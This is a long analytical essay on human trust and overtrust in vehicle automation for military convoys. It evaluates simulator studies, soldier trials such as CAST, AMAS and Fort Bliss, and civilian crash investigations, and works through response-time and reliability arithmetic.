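On one drive the car gave no messages. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". On the third, the voice gave the same warning, then told the driver either to take control or that she didn't need to do anything. All the messages were correct.

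| Average result | No message | Warning | Warning and instruction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 0.02 |
| Rating of own understanding | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| Time spent looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| Time from a stopped vehicle appearing to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s | 0.04 |
| Distance from the vehicle before changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m | 0.048 |

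Both kinds of message raised trust. Judging by the published standard errors, the rise from 27.8 to 31.3 was fairly large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Drivers also looked at the road about a third less. Adding the instruction improved their understanding but did not significantly change their trust. The University of Michigan's own summary, the Automotive Research Center's *ARC Team Explores Drivers' Trust in Automated Cars* (2020), overstates the instruction's effect by reporting that drivers trusted the automation most when it also suggested what to do.

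Drivers who take over late may only be waiting for an instruction, although Petersen and colleagues treat the delay as a sign of trust. In their study, the instruction to take over came about 9 seconds after a stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers who received it took over at 9.9 seconds on average. Drivers who received only a plain warning, also at about 9 seconds, took over at 8.0 seconds on average, so some of them must have seen the vehicle and acted before the warning. Heart rate and its variability, which the researchers also measured as possible signs of trust, did not differ significantly between conditions.

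On the second task, drivers completed about 145 searches per drive, and neither the messages nor trust reliably affected this number on its own. Drivers who trusted the car more completed more searches when they received the full instructions, but trust made little difference when they received no message or only a warning (interaction estimate 3.83, 95 per cent interval 1.23 to 6.43). So persuading soldiers to trust a truck that gives them no messages might produce little extra surveillance.

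### Whether the extra reliance was warranted

A car that always gives a correct warning is safer to leave alone than one that gives none, so the Michigan drivers had good reason to trust it somewhat more. But the 2019 experiment included no false or missing warnings, so it couldn't show whether drivers would have trusted a poor system less. The 2018 experiment was a better test of calibration because it varied the quality of the warnings, and drivers' stated trust fell when the warnings got worse.

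Looking at the road only 12 per cent of the time is reasonable if the messages never fail, but if one does, the driver loses most of their protection. Even when everything worked, drivers who received instructions changed lanes an average of 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, only 9 metres before the penalty zone. At 70 mph, 85 metres is 2.7 seconds from a collision. A loaded truck on gravel would need a much larger margin.

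The experiment also rewarded drivers for looking away. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, explained in Michigan Robotics' *Building trust between driverless car and driver* that the team wanted drivers to be distracted by another task but still able to take back control. Dawn Tilbury, who led the project, told the Automotive Research Center that the aim was "Not blind trust, but appropriate trust". The Army is interested because the work might one day let it replace one of the two soldiers who now operate a vehicle.

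By that standard, the 2019 results show that reliance increased but not that it became more appropriate. The performance analysis counts searches but leaves out the penalties for collisions, emergency stops and close calls. A driver who completed ten more searches and caused one more emergency stop would look better in that analysis, although her overall score would be 15 points lower.

### Pride in driving skill

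A sergeant who has driven trucks for ten years may resent a computer that corrects her steering. It is hard to say how often pride keeps military automation switched off, because a driver who really is better than the system also prefers to drive by hand.

A proud driver has little reason to object to stability control, because it brakes each wheel separately, which she can't do with one brake pedal. Tom Stafford, who helped set the Army's requirements for mine-resistant trucks, told Parsons that the system makes up for inexperience and also helps experienced drivers when something unexpected happens. The drivers in the Nevada evaluation widely believed that it would help inexperienced drivers, which a proud driver can believe without admitting that she needs help herself.

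Professional drivers can also like assistance that leaves the driving to them. Defaiya's *Oshkosh Defense New Driver Assist Safety Systems at AUSA* (2014) reports that an "overwhelming percentage" of commercial truck drivers who tried crash warnings in a field test preferred trucks that had them and felt more aware of the traffic and their position in the lane. This civilian finding deserves some caution because it comes from an announcement of Oshkosh's own products.

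Lane keeping on a rough track is a harder case, because the sergeant may be right that she steers better than the system. If she is, an instructor who treats her refusal as vanity is pushing her to accept worse steering.

### Fear of blame

The driver of a partially automated truck is responsible for the system's mistakes as well as her own, so she may switch it off even if she knows it is safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious accident happens on 1 per cent of trips with the system on and 2 per cent when she drives by hand, and that either accident would do 500 points of harm. If the truck crashes with the system on, she expects another 700 points of blame for failing to stop it. If she crashes while driving by hand, she expects only 50, because her commander accepts that drivers have accidents. Her expected loss per trip is therefore 12 points with the system on and 11 with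 it off.

- Handing over: 0.01 × (500 + 700) = 12 points
- Driving: 0.02 × (500 + 50) = 11 points

She drives by hand and doubles the risk of an accident, although her trust in the truck is perfectly calibrated. A different rule about blame would change her mind, but better sensors or a clearer display might not. For example, a commander could promise to treat a crash as the system's fault, but only if the driver was watching the road and stayed within the operating limits. The cab would need a recorder to show whether the driver had met those conditions.

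Soldiers have some reason to expect blame, since GAO found that the services attributed accidents to people far more often than to machinery. Commanders face a similar problem. In *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Luber and Navas (2025) write that a commander must be willing to accept what an autonomous vehicle does even if the mission fails or soldiers die. Commanders who keep human drivers avoid having to explain why they sent an autonomous vehicle.

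### When automation gets in the way of the mission

Drivers sometimes refuse automation for reasons unrelated to how well it performs. A crew in an ambush may have to ram a wreck out of the way, and automatic braking could stop them. A driver under fire might also rather scrape the vehicle in her blind spot than let AMAS block her lane change.

Stability control can also hinder drivers. It can brake the wheels and cut engine power, but a truck in deep mud or sand may need to keep its wheels spinning to avoid getting stuck. The system on the Army's mine-resistant trucks therefore has an off switch, which Parsons says is intended for conditions such as slippery off-road ground.

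Radar and lidar send out signals, and Luber and Navas warn that an enemy can detect them and target the vehicle or jam its sensors. A crew that is trying to hide may have to switch off the sensors that adaptive cruise control and automatic braking depend on, even if they work well. Cameras send out no signals, but they perform worse in dust and smoke.

Drivers who can switch automation off may leave it off for too long. If a soldier disables automatic braking for a whole 300-mile trip because she expects an ambush on one two-mile stretch, she gives up its protection on the other 298 miles. An override that works at once, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor, would let her keep automatic braking on until she has to ram something. The override would have to be hard to trigger by accident, and she would need to know when automatic braking was active again.

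### Reluctance higher up

Resistance within an army can keep automation from reaching drivers at all. Luber and Navas, both US military reservists, blame slow adoption partly on culture. They say that soldiers distrust a "black box" that chooses a route without showing why, and that commanders are cautious because few have trained with autonomous vehicles. Transport, logistics and engineering specialists may fear for their careers, and commanders may resist a change that leaves them with fewer people to command.

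These explanations are plausible, but Luber and Navas offer no survey or other count of how many soldiers or commanders feel this way. They also advocate that the Pentagon stop buying ground vehicles without autonomous functions, and Luber has worked on bids for Anduril, a defence company that sells autonomous systems.

Much of the delay they describe has little to do with attitudes to automation. They argue that the Army buys vehicles through long programmes built around hardware, while software changes much faster. Programmes that disappoint early are often cancelled or remain prototypes indefinitely, and even successful prototypes may not get permanent funding. In March 2025 the Army chose Textron's vehicle for its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, but in May it paused the programme, calling it expensive and too focused on hardware.

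They also give commanders reasons to wait. They write that autonomous vehicles still struggle with rubble, soft soil and narrow alleys, and that software trained on too little combat data can fail in rare but critical situations. Yet they want the Pentagon to buy and deploy the vehicles at scale "right away". RAND, which feared moving too early, advised the Army to accurately assess how ready the trucks were and to set clear technical requirements to reduce risks such as cyberattack.

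Luber and Navas also describe what they call the "one robot, two soldiers" problem. In several field experiments, a robot needed more human effort than it replaced, because it could need a remote operator, a drone watching overhead or an escort. A commander is right to leave a vehicle in the motor pool if it occupies two soldiers to free one.

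## How overtrust arises and why it is dangerous in a convoy

A soldier who uses the automation every day may come to trust it too much. This can happen even if her opinion of it doesn't change, because the amount of trust that is right in clear air is too much in dust. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) points out that drivers usually recognise overtrust only afterwards, because at the time they can't easily tell whether the system can cope.

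### From a good record to a late takeover

Overtrust usually starts with a long run of success. The truck drives for weeks without a mistake, and the driver checks it less often because her checks never find anything. She turns her spare attention to the radio, the map or the hills. When the truck then reaches a road or weather outside its operating limits, she notices too late to take over.

A perfect record proves less than she might think. If a truck has never failed, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at the usual 95 per cent level) is roughly

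highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of trips

After 30 perfect trips, the truck could still fail on one trip in ten. The formula holds only if the next trip is like the others. If all 30 were in clear air, she has learned almost nothing about how the truck drives in dust.

If a driver checks a truck less because it has improved, she can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck makes ten dangerous mistakes every 10,000 miles and its wary driver catches 95 per cent of them, so she misses one every 20,000 miles. Engineers then cut the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles. If she relaxes and catches only 40 per cent, she misses slightly more than before, about one every 16,700 miles.

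Even a few minutes of watching automation succeed can affect people's choices. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 university students videos of a simulated Level 3 car. One group first watched ten clips in which the car succeeded, and the other watched ten in which it failed. Both groups then watched 20 more clips, in which the car succeeded 95, 80 or 70 per cent of the time. Each clip paused before the outcome so that the students could say whether they would take over.

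The students' trust ratings soon matched the car's accuracy, but their takeover choices still depended on the first ten clips. The choices of the group that had seen only successes more often matched the car's subsequent performance. This does not prove overtrust. The car succeeded in at least 70 per cent of the test clips, so the choices of a student who never took over would have matched its performance at least 70 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that early success makes people more willing to leave automation in control, at least when they are watching videos and can't get hurt.

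Drivers can also grow comfortable with a system that often needs help. In the civilian paper *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people take two half-hour drives in a large moving simulator. On one drive, the car asked the driver to take over at every difficult event. Yet most drivers' comfort rose or held steady over the session, and only one driver's comfort declined for longer than a single rating. The car always asked in time, though, so the drivers had some reason to feel comfortable.

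### Why people are poor monitors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch for failures, which people do badly when almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, she must take over quickly, in a situation too hard for the machine, using skills she no longer practises every day. Schwarz and colleagues cite Bainbridge for the point that automating an operator's easy tasks can make the difficult ones harder.

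Later research supports her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes in the United States, reviews this research in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and distinguishes drivers whose minds wander from drivers who deliberately misuse the system, for example by watching a video. An army can punish a driver for watching a video, but orders can't keep a driver's mind from wandering. This loss of vigilance can affect any driver, including those whom Neubauer and colleagues did not judge prone to overtrust.

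Part of the problem is that failures are rare. In one experiment that NTSB cites, half the road clips contained a hazard, and people could judge the clips with 80 per cent accuracy after less than half a second of video. In another, only 1 per cent of clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57 per cent of the hazards even though they were obvious. A soldier may do worse, because supervising a truck all night is harder than watching short clips in a laboratory, or she may do better, because she sees the road continuously and her life depends on spotting hazards.

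Military drivers face a further difficulty because an army also wants them to scan for threats. A soldier in a following truck therefore has to watch for both threats and automation failures, which are rare and appear in different places. She will also tend to be looking away when the lead truck brakes hard. It is most likely to do so just after something explodes or runs into the road, and an explosion to one side will draw her eyes away from the truck.

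### How many seconds she has

Suppose the lead truck brakes hard and the automation in the truck behind fails to react. If both trucks can brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop. That distance cancels out, and the following truck avoids a collision if its driver starts braking before it has used up the gap:

time to respond = gap ÷ speed

At 55 mph a truck covers 24.6 metres per second. Over the Army's target range of gaps, the driver has this long:

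| Gap | At 55 mph | At 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 m | 2.0 s | 4.5 s |
| 150 m | 6.1 s | 13.4 s |

In that time she has to see what is happening, realise that her own truck isn't braking and press the pedal. The next table compares that time with measured response times, all from civilian research that the NTSB or Schwarz and colleagues report.

| What the drivers were doing | Average response | Distance covered at 55 mph |
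|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand, eyes just back on the road after a glance under 1.1 s | 1.5 s | 37 m |
| The same, after a glance over 1.6 s | 2.0 s | 49 m |
| Using automation on a test track, with an urgent alert and a real threat ahead | 2.1 s | 52 m |
| Playing a trivia game in an automated car, with 5 or 10 s of notice | 4.1 s | 102 m |

At 10 metres, nobody could respond in time, and an average driver with an urgent alert would still be slightly too late at 50 metres. At 150 metres, even most of the trivia players would respond in time. Their response times had a standard deviation of 1.04 seconds, so if the times followed a bell curve, about 3 per cent of responses would take longer than 6.1 seconds.

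The trivia players may have been slow partly because they had time to spare. But the car always told them to take over, and a soldier supervising partial automation can't count on that. Schwarz and colleagues call a failure without a warning "particularly concerning", but they didn't test one. If a truck gives no warning, the soldier has to notice that something is wrong before taking over.

Pressing a pedal is also only the start of a takeover. Schwarz and colleagues found that drivers could take 20 seconds or more to return their full attention to the road, and up to 30 seconds to steer normally. The 20-second figure is probably too high, because the researchers averaged each driver's gaze over the previous 17 seconds. Even if every driver had immediately looked back at the road and kept watching it, the measure would have taken many seconds to recover.

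The time budget also limits how long a soldier can look for an ambush. If the leader brakes just as she turns her head, she has to finish her glance and respond within that budget. At 55 mph with a 50-metre gap, a 1.5-second response leaves half a second for the glance, which is too short to search a ridge. A 150-metre gap leaves about four seconds, after allowing for the slower response that follows a long glance. So at short gaps and high speed, she can't both scan the hills properly and be a reliable backup for the brakes.

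The equal-braking assumption underestimates the gap a following truck needs when the leader hits a mine and stops almost instantly. A loaded truck on gravel needs about 100 metres to stop from 55 mph, so even a 150-metre gap leaves the driver only 50 metres, or two seconds, to respond.

A larger gap to the vehicle ahead does not give the driver more time to respond if the steering fails. A truck heading two degrees off the line of the road at 55 mph drifts sideways at about 0.86 metres per second. With a metre to spare, the driver has about 1.2 seconds to correct it.

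The more drivers a convoy has, the more likely it is that at least one responds too late. If each of seven drivers has a 90 per cent chance of responding in time, and their chances are independent, the chance that all seven do is only 48 per cent. In practice, their chances aren't independent, since one dust cloud can blind several drivers. This makes it more likely that all seven respond in time, but also that several crash together.

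### Barrels and cones at Fort Bliss

In 2008, US Army researchers Alban and colleagues had 13 soldiers each supervise a four-wheeled robot at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each soldier rode in a modified Stryker armoured vehicle, which a safety driver drove along a desert track, and used a screen inside to guide the smaller robot along a marked route at no more than 16 km/h. The robot could detect barrels but was known to be unable to detect traffic cones, and its planned route ran through some of the cones.

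Each soldier completed two missions in each of three control modes. In the first, the soldier drove the robot by remote control throughout. In the second, the robot drove itself until the soldier switched to remote control to get past an obstacle. In the third, the soldier steered a target point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot, and the robot chose its own path to that point.

| Average result | Remote control | Automation with remote-control takeover | Automation with a steerable target |
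|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the mission | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time halted at an obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |
| Share of time the robot drove itself | 0% | 47% | 45% |
| Accuracy on questions about what would happen next | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Automation made the missions more than 40 per cent longer. If the table gives the robot's share of driving over the whole mission, soldiers in the second mode still drove by hand for about 757 seconds, only a quarter less than with remote control alone. A supervisor who has to step in this often gains little free time.

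About once a minute, the soldiers also answered a question over their headphones, such as how long the robot would take to reach a certain area. They seemed to predict its progress less accurately when it drove itself. Alban and colleagues attribute this to soldiers not watching the robot constantly, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Soldiers answered these questions fastest in the second mode. Most of the questions were about the robot, so they can't show whether automation helped soldiers notice threats around them.

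The results don't show whether the soldiers overtrusted the robot and let it hit the cones, because they include no count of cones hit. The experiment was also a poor test of whether soldiers would have stepped in unprompted, since the experimenters prompted them about which mode to use. Alban and colleagues thought a lack of trust might explain why the steerable target did badly, because all 13 soldiers were tank drivers, trained to keep direct control of their vehicle.

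In interviews, the soldiers rated remote control nine out of ten, the automation seven and the steerable target four. All 13 said they would use the automation in the field, partly because it freed them to search for roadside bombs. But they worried about its judgement and noted that it didn't treat water as an obstacle.

The experiment is valuable because it tested soldiers on real desert tracks, but it was too short to produce complacency. Based on the shares in the table, the robot drove itself for only about 45 minutes per soldier across all six missions, after half a day of training. The soldiers also supervised the robot from a distance, so a crash would have damaged the robot without hurting them.

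### Two fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania

Civilian crashes show more clearly how months of familiarity can affect drivers. On a February night in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that allows hands-free driving. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB found evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do.

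The driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, twice the time that a 150-metre gap gives a convoy driver at 55 mph, but he neither braked nor steered. Another motorist a little way ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes. In the 30 seconds before the crash, the car twice warned the driver to watch the road. In the last five seconds, he looked at the navigation screen for four seconds and at the road for one, split across three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Armies might also try driver monitors as a remedy for overtrust, but this car's monitor classed him as attentive.

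At speeds above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore a stopped vehicle if the sensors have never detected it moving, because Ford feared that the car would brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention this rule. Army convoys would drive more slowly, but a similar rule at lower speeds could be dangerous in dust. If a following truck's sensors lost the leader and detected it again only after it had stopped, the system might treat it as a fixed object and not brake.

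Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The NTSB blames overreliance on automation in both crashes, but the Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence because the Mach-E driver might have crashed without any automation. Her blood alcohol was probably about twice the legal limit, she was probably using her phone, and the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

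A well-trained soldier is unlikely to drive drunk, so the San Antonio crash is more relevant to soldiers. That driver was sober, knew the system and was looking at a map, which a soldier in a convoy often has to do.

It is harder to show that trust caused him to look away, because people also look at maps when driving by hand. The same problem arises with an earlier fatal crash of a partially automated car, in Florida in 2016. Liu and Hiraoka treat that crash as a sign of overtrust because the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. But a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel, so the time he spent holding it doesn't by itself show what he was attending to or how much he trusted the car.

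Studies of many drivers provide more convincing evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied drivers of Volvos with partial automation for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. Some learned to do this while still passing the car's attention checks. NTSB cites several other road studies with similar results. Some of these drivers may have switched the automation on because they already wanted to use their phones, so it may not have caused all the extra distraction. The same would be true of a soldier who switched it on to scan the hills.

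### When the camera can't see

The closest civilian parallel to a dusty convoy is a set of Tesla crashes that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2024. The crashes happened when sun glare or something in the air had reduced visibility. The cars were using Full Self-Driving, which relies only on cameras and, despite its name, needs a driver to supervise it.

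NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view had degraded, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an update to the system might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, without yet deciding whether the cars have a defect.

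A driver waiting for an alert would have had no time to use it. This matters in a convoy because each truck raises dust that can hide it from the truck behind, which must avoid hitting it. A military kit with radar should do better than cameras alone. Still, the crashes show that a system can lose its view of the road without detecting the loss, so a soldier who assumes that no alert means no problem would be overtrusting it. The crashes don't show how often this happens, because NHTSA picked ones that had occurred in poor visibility, out of a fleet of about 2.4 million cars.

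### What the crash counts can show

Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NTSB found that by December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special crash investigations involving Teslas since 2016.

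These figures don't mean that Teslas are 70 times as dangerous as Fords. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about crashes, and 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came from this data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. The counts also don't account for how far people drove with the automation on, and they can include crashes in which neither the system nor the driver was at fault.

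Comparing similar cars is a better way to judge the overall effect. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan cars, which had no fewer crashes with partial automation than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

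The main weakness of this work, as Automotive Fleet explains, is that the researchers couldn't tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed. They used insurance claims and police reports from 17 states. The police-report study at least concentrated on the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that automation ought to prevent. It covered BMWs from as early as 2013, so newer systems may do better or worse.

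A lack of benefit is also different from harm. Partial automation may prevent some crashes while distraction causes about as many others, or it may have little effect either way because automatic braking had already prevented the crashes that were easiest to avoid. IIHS's comparison can't distinguish these explanations, so it is only weak evidence of overtrust.

Neither GAO's accident review nor the Fort Bliss experiment traces a military crash to overtrust in automation. The evidence that overtrust is dangerous in convoys therefore comes from civilian crashes, laboratory work and calculations based on gaps and speeds. The absence of military cases is not very reassuring. GAO's figures end in 2019, before most of the Army's older Humvees had even basic stability control. NTSB could explain the San Antonio crash as well as it did only because the car had recorded where its driver was looking.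 If a truck keeps no such record, investigators may attribute the same kind of crash to an inattentive driver.

### Driving harder because the truck is safer

A driver may also respond to a safety feature by taking more risks. Liu and Hiraoka, who offer a theory but no experiment, base their model of overtrust partly on "risk homeostasis", the theory that each driver accepts a certain level of risk. If the risk she perceives falls below that level, she drives less carefully until the two match again. A driver who thinks automation has made her truck safer might therefore drive faster, leave a smaller gap or pay less attention.

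Overtrust is most dangerous when a feature protects the driver from one kind of accident but her new behaviour exposes her to another. For example, the vehicle that tips over at about 76 km/h on a bend with a radius of 50 metres experiences a sideways force that grows with the square of its speed. If its driver used to take the bend at 55 km/h, she reached about 52 per cent of the force needed to tip the vehicle. If stability control gives her the confidence to take the bend at 65 km/h, she reaches about 73 per cent. The system may still correct a skid, but she has lost much of her margin against a rollover.

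NTSB cites several studies finding that collision warnings and automatic braking reduce crashes. The strongest form of the theory, in which drivers always take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement, therefore can't be right for every feature. Perhaps drivers don't compensate much for automatic braking because they rarely notice it doing anything. They notice partial automation every minute it is on, so it should affect their behaviour more. The IIHS results are consistent with this idea but don't prove it.

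The Army could test this on its own drivers while it still has Humvees with and without stability control. It could tell soldiers which version they are driving and record how fast each soldier takes the same bends in both. If they corner faster when they know they have stability control, they are losing at least some of its safety benefit.

Soldiers have less freedom than civilians to choose their speed and spacing because a convoy commander sets both, so the commander may be the one who takes the extra risk. A commander who believes the trucks will brake for themselves might cut the gap at 55 mph from 60 metres to 30 to keep the convoy together. Each following driver would then have 1.2 seconds to respond to a failure instead of 2.4, even if none of them trusts the automation any more than before.

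## What trials with soldiers show about acceptance and workload

Since at least 2007, the US Army has been testing trucks that automatically follow a leader, partly to find out whether they give drivers more time to look for threats. Acceptance is harder to judge than workload in these trials because soldiers who use the automation under orders haven't chosen it.

### Looking for bombs instead of driving

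The Convoy Active Safety Technologies system (CAST), the Army's early attempt at a cheap convoy-following kit, controlled a following truck so that its driver could search the roadside for bombs. The Army ran two "Warfighter Experiments" with it, at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia in autumn 2007 and at the Nevada Automotive Test Center a year later. Both compared automatic following with manual driving and examined the trucks' performance and the physiological effects on drivers.

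Magnuson's *Robo-convoy* describes tests at Fort A.P. Hill with two trucks. A person drove the first, which sent data about its movements to the second. The driver of the second had a box with four buttons and a light. Green meant the system had "high confidence" that the trucks were in contact, amber meant caution, and red meant she should take the wheel. A driver searching a ditch for wires may not see the light turn red, so the prototype also made a high-pitched squeal.

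CAST's developers concluded that the system let drivers pay more attention to security. *U.S. Army’s self-driving truck a long way from the action*, a blog post in the trucking magazine Overdrive, repeats a defence journal's figure that people who didn't have to drive were 25 per cent better at spotting roadside bombs. The figure is ambiguous. If drivers found 8 of 20 mock bombs while steering, "25 per cent better" could mean they found 10 with the automation on (25 per cent more) or 13 (25 percentage points more). It could also mean they raised fewer false alarms.

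Even if the gain was real, it came from drivers looking away from the road. To judge whether the trade was worthwhile, the Army would also need to know how quickly those drivers took the wheel when the light turned red. Physiological measures can't resolve this question, because a slower heartbeat could mean either that the automation had reduced a driver's strain or that the driver had stopped paying attention.

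The people building the technology also helped to evaluate it. Edward Schoenherr, the Army project manager who explained CAST's aims to Magnuson, co-wrote *Evaluation of semi-autonomous convoy driving* (Davis, Animashaun and colleagues, 2008). This overlap is common in military engineering and doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent team might have looked harder for drawbacks.

### Who gets the relief

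A truck crew usually has a driver and someone else who looks for threats, and automation might help one without helping the other. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) tested this with 240 people in 40 teams of six. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center supported the work, and two of its engineers were co-authors. The participants were civilians from around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with an average age of about 25, and only three had served in the armed forces.

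Each team had three drivers and three lookouts, paired in three linked simulators that formed a convoy. The lead driver drove a straight route at 45 mph, and each follower tried to stay 100 feet behind the vehicle in front. Everyone searched for assigned targets, such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian. The lookouts also watched a tablet and tapped it when a shape matched a written description. This task stood in for the constant monitoring that soldiers do.

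Teams made four 16-minute drives in random order. One drive had no assistance. On another, the vehicles drove themselves, but the drivers had to stay attentive in case they needed to take back control. Stevenson calls these vehicles fully autonomous, though needing an attentive driver makes them partially automated. On a third drive, a detection system alerted the lookout in the lead vehicle when its cameras picked up the target. The fourth combined automated driving with target detection.

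After each drive, participants rated six kinds of workload from 0 to 100. Averaging the six published ratings gives these totals:

| | No assistance | Target detection | Automated driving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 41 | 40 | 31 | 33 |
| Lookouts | 48 | 49 | 48 | 49 |

Automated driving cut the drivers' workload by about a quarter but did not reduce the lookouts' workload. The drivers' ratings of physical demand fell from 28 to 15, while their ratings of mental demand fell only from 52 to 46. This is roughly what we would expect if they stopped steering but kept watching.

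The rating for the effort of monitoring performance fell the most, from 58 to 39. Stevenson takes this to mean that drivers became less involved in searching for targets. If so, the automation had the opposite of the effect the Army wanted from CAST, which was for drivers to use their spare attention to help the lookouts. But a driver who doesn't have to maintain speed or a gap also has less of her own performance to monitor, so the rating could have fallen even if she searched just as hard. A count of the targets each driver spotted would show which explanation is right, but the paper covers only workload.

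Stevenson also argues that automation shifted more of the burden onto the lookouts, but the ratings don't support this. The lookouts' workload stayed the same, and the gap between the two jobs widened only because the drivers' work got easier.

The trial's design may partly explain the detection system's poor results. Only one of the three lookouts received its alerts, so if her workload had fallen by 9 points, the average for all three would have fallen by only 3. She also had to keep up with the shapes task, which the system couldn't do for her. A real crew could divide the work differently, for example by giving the driver of an automated truck part of the roadside to search. This would reduce the lookouts' work too, but it would make the driver a worse backup for the automation.

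The paper does not describe any automation failures that the drivers had to respond to. At 45 mph, a 100-foot gap gives a driver about 1.5 seconds to respond if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, so a lower workload was safe only as long as the simulated automation worked.

### What mileage can show

The Army's next major convoy system was AMAS, the kit that Lockheed Martin developed for existing trucks. In 2014 the company's programme manager, David Simon, told Army Technology that soldiers and marines would assess the benefits of AMAS in a six-week demonstration that summer. A larger trial followed at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri and Fort Bliss in Texas. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017), soldiers and Lockheed Martin staff ran the system for more than 55,000 miles over several months. In some convoys, a soldier drove the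 first truck and three or four other trucks followed automatically.

The Army's 2015 target for leader-follower systems was an average of 15,000 miles between failures that abort the system. By the rule for perfect records, engineers would need about 3 × 15,000 = 45,000 miles without such a failure to show, at the usual 95 per cent level, that a system met the target. With one failure, they would need about 71,000. The 55,000 AMAS miles would therefore be just enough if no such failure had occurred, but Heavy Duty Trucking gives no count of failures.

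The AMAS trial covered much too little distance to show that the kit prevents crashes. NHTSA found no rear-end crashes of the kind collision-avoidance systems are meant to prevent in a civilian field study of heavy trucks that had the systems and covered over 3 million miles. The AMAS trial covered less than 2 per cent of that distance, so a crash-free record would have been unremarkable with or without the kit.

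The measure of acceptance is the share of available miles that soldiers chose to drive with the automation on. Using it for 55,000 miles would mean they accepted it if it was available for 60,000, but mostly didn't if it was available for 200,000. Total mileage is also a poor measure of how varied the driving was, since thousands of those miles may have been on the same few roads.

Soldiers of the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, used automated trucks in their regular training. Military Times reports that the company had 60 of the Army's 80 trucks with leader-follower kits and ran a three-to-five-day training mission every month. Major Benjamin Hormann, the Army's projects officer for ground vehicle robotics, described the results to journalists in September 2021. By then, soldiers had ridden along for at least 2,000 unmanned miles over a few years.

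Split among 60 trucks, 2,000 miles is about 33 miles each. If the Army counted each follower's miles separately, a convoy with nine followers would reach the total after only 222 miles of road, less than one long supply run. That is enough for soldiers to learn the controls and find annoyances, but probably not enough for them to become complacent. At the Army's target reliability, the chance of a single aborting failure in that distance would be only about one in eight.

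Soldiers at Fort Polk did get the system changed. They asked for grid lines on the cameras they used for remote driving and, according to Hormann, had them 90 days later. The request suggests that they were using the cameras seriously. But this kind of feedback works only for problems that users notice, such as difficulty judging distance on a screen. A driver who trusts her truck too much won't notice a problem to report until the truck fails.

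Zych, Silver and colleagues describe a Marine Corps experiment with two cargo trucks. In a project begun in 2010, Oshkosh Defense and the National Robotics Engineering Center had equipped the trucks to drive without crews. The Marines tested whether a training programme prepared novices to operate them, then compared a convoy that included the trucks with a fully manned one across the same range of scenarios. This comparison shows what the automation changes, which 55,000 miles driven only with automation can't. The project's developers wrote this account too.

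### What praise can show

Kathryn Hasse of Lockheed Martin said that soldiers in the AMAS trial gave "very positive feedback". She said the system let them get on with soldiering instead of driving trucks. This is a company's summary of its potential customers' opinions, and some of the people running the trucks were Lockheed employees. A company can truthfully quote a few enthusiasts even if most soldiers disliked the system. To judge the praise, we would need to know how many soldiers answered, what they were asked and what the unhappy ones said.

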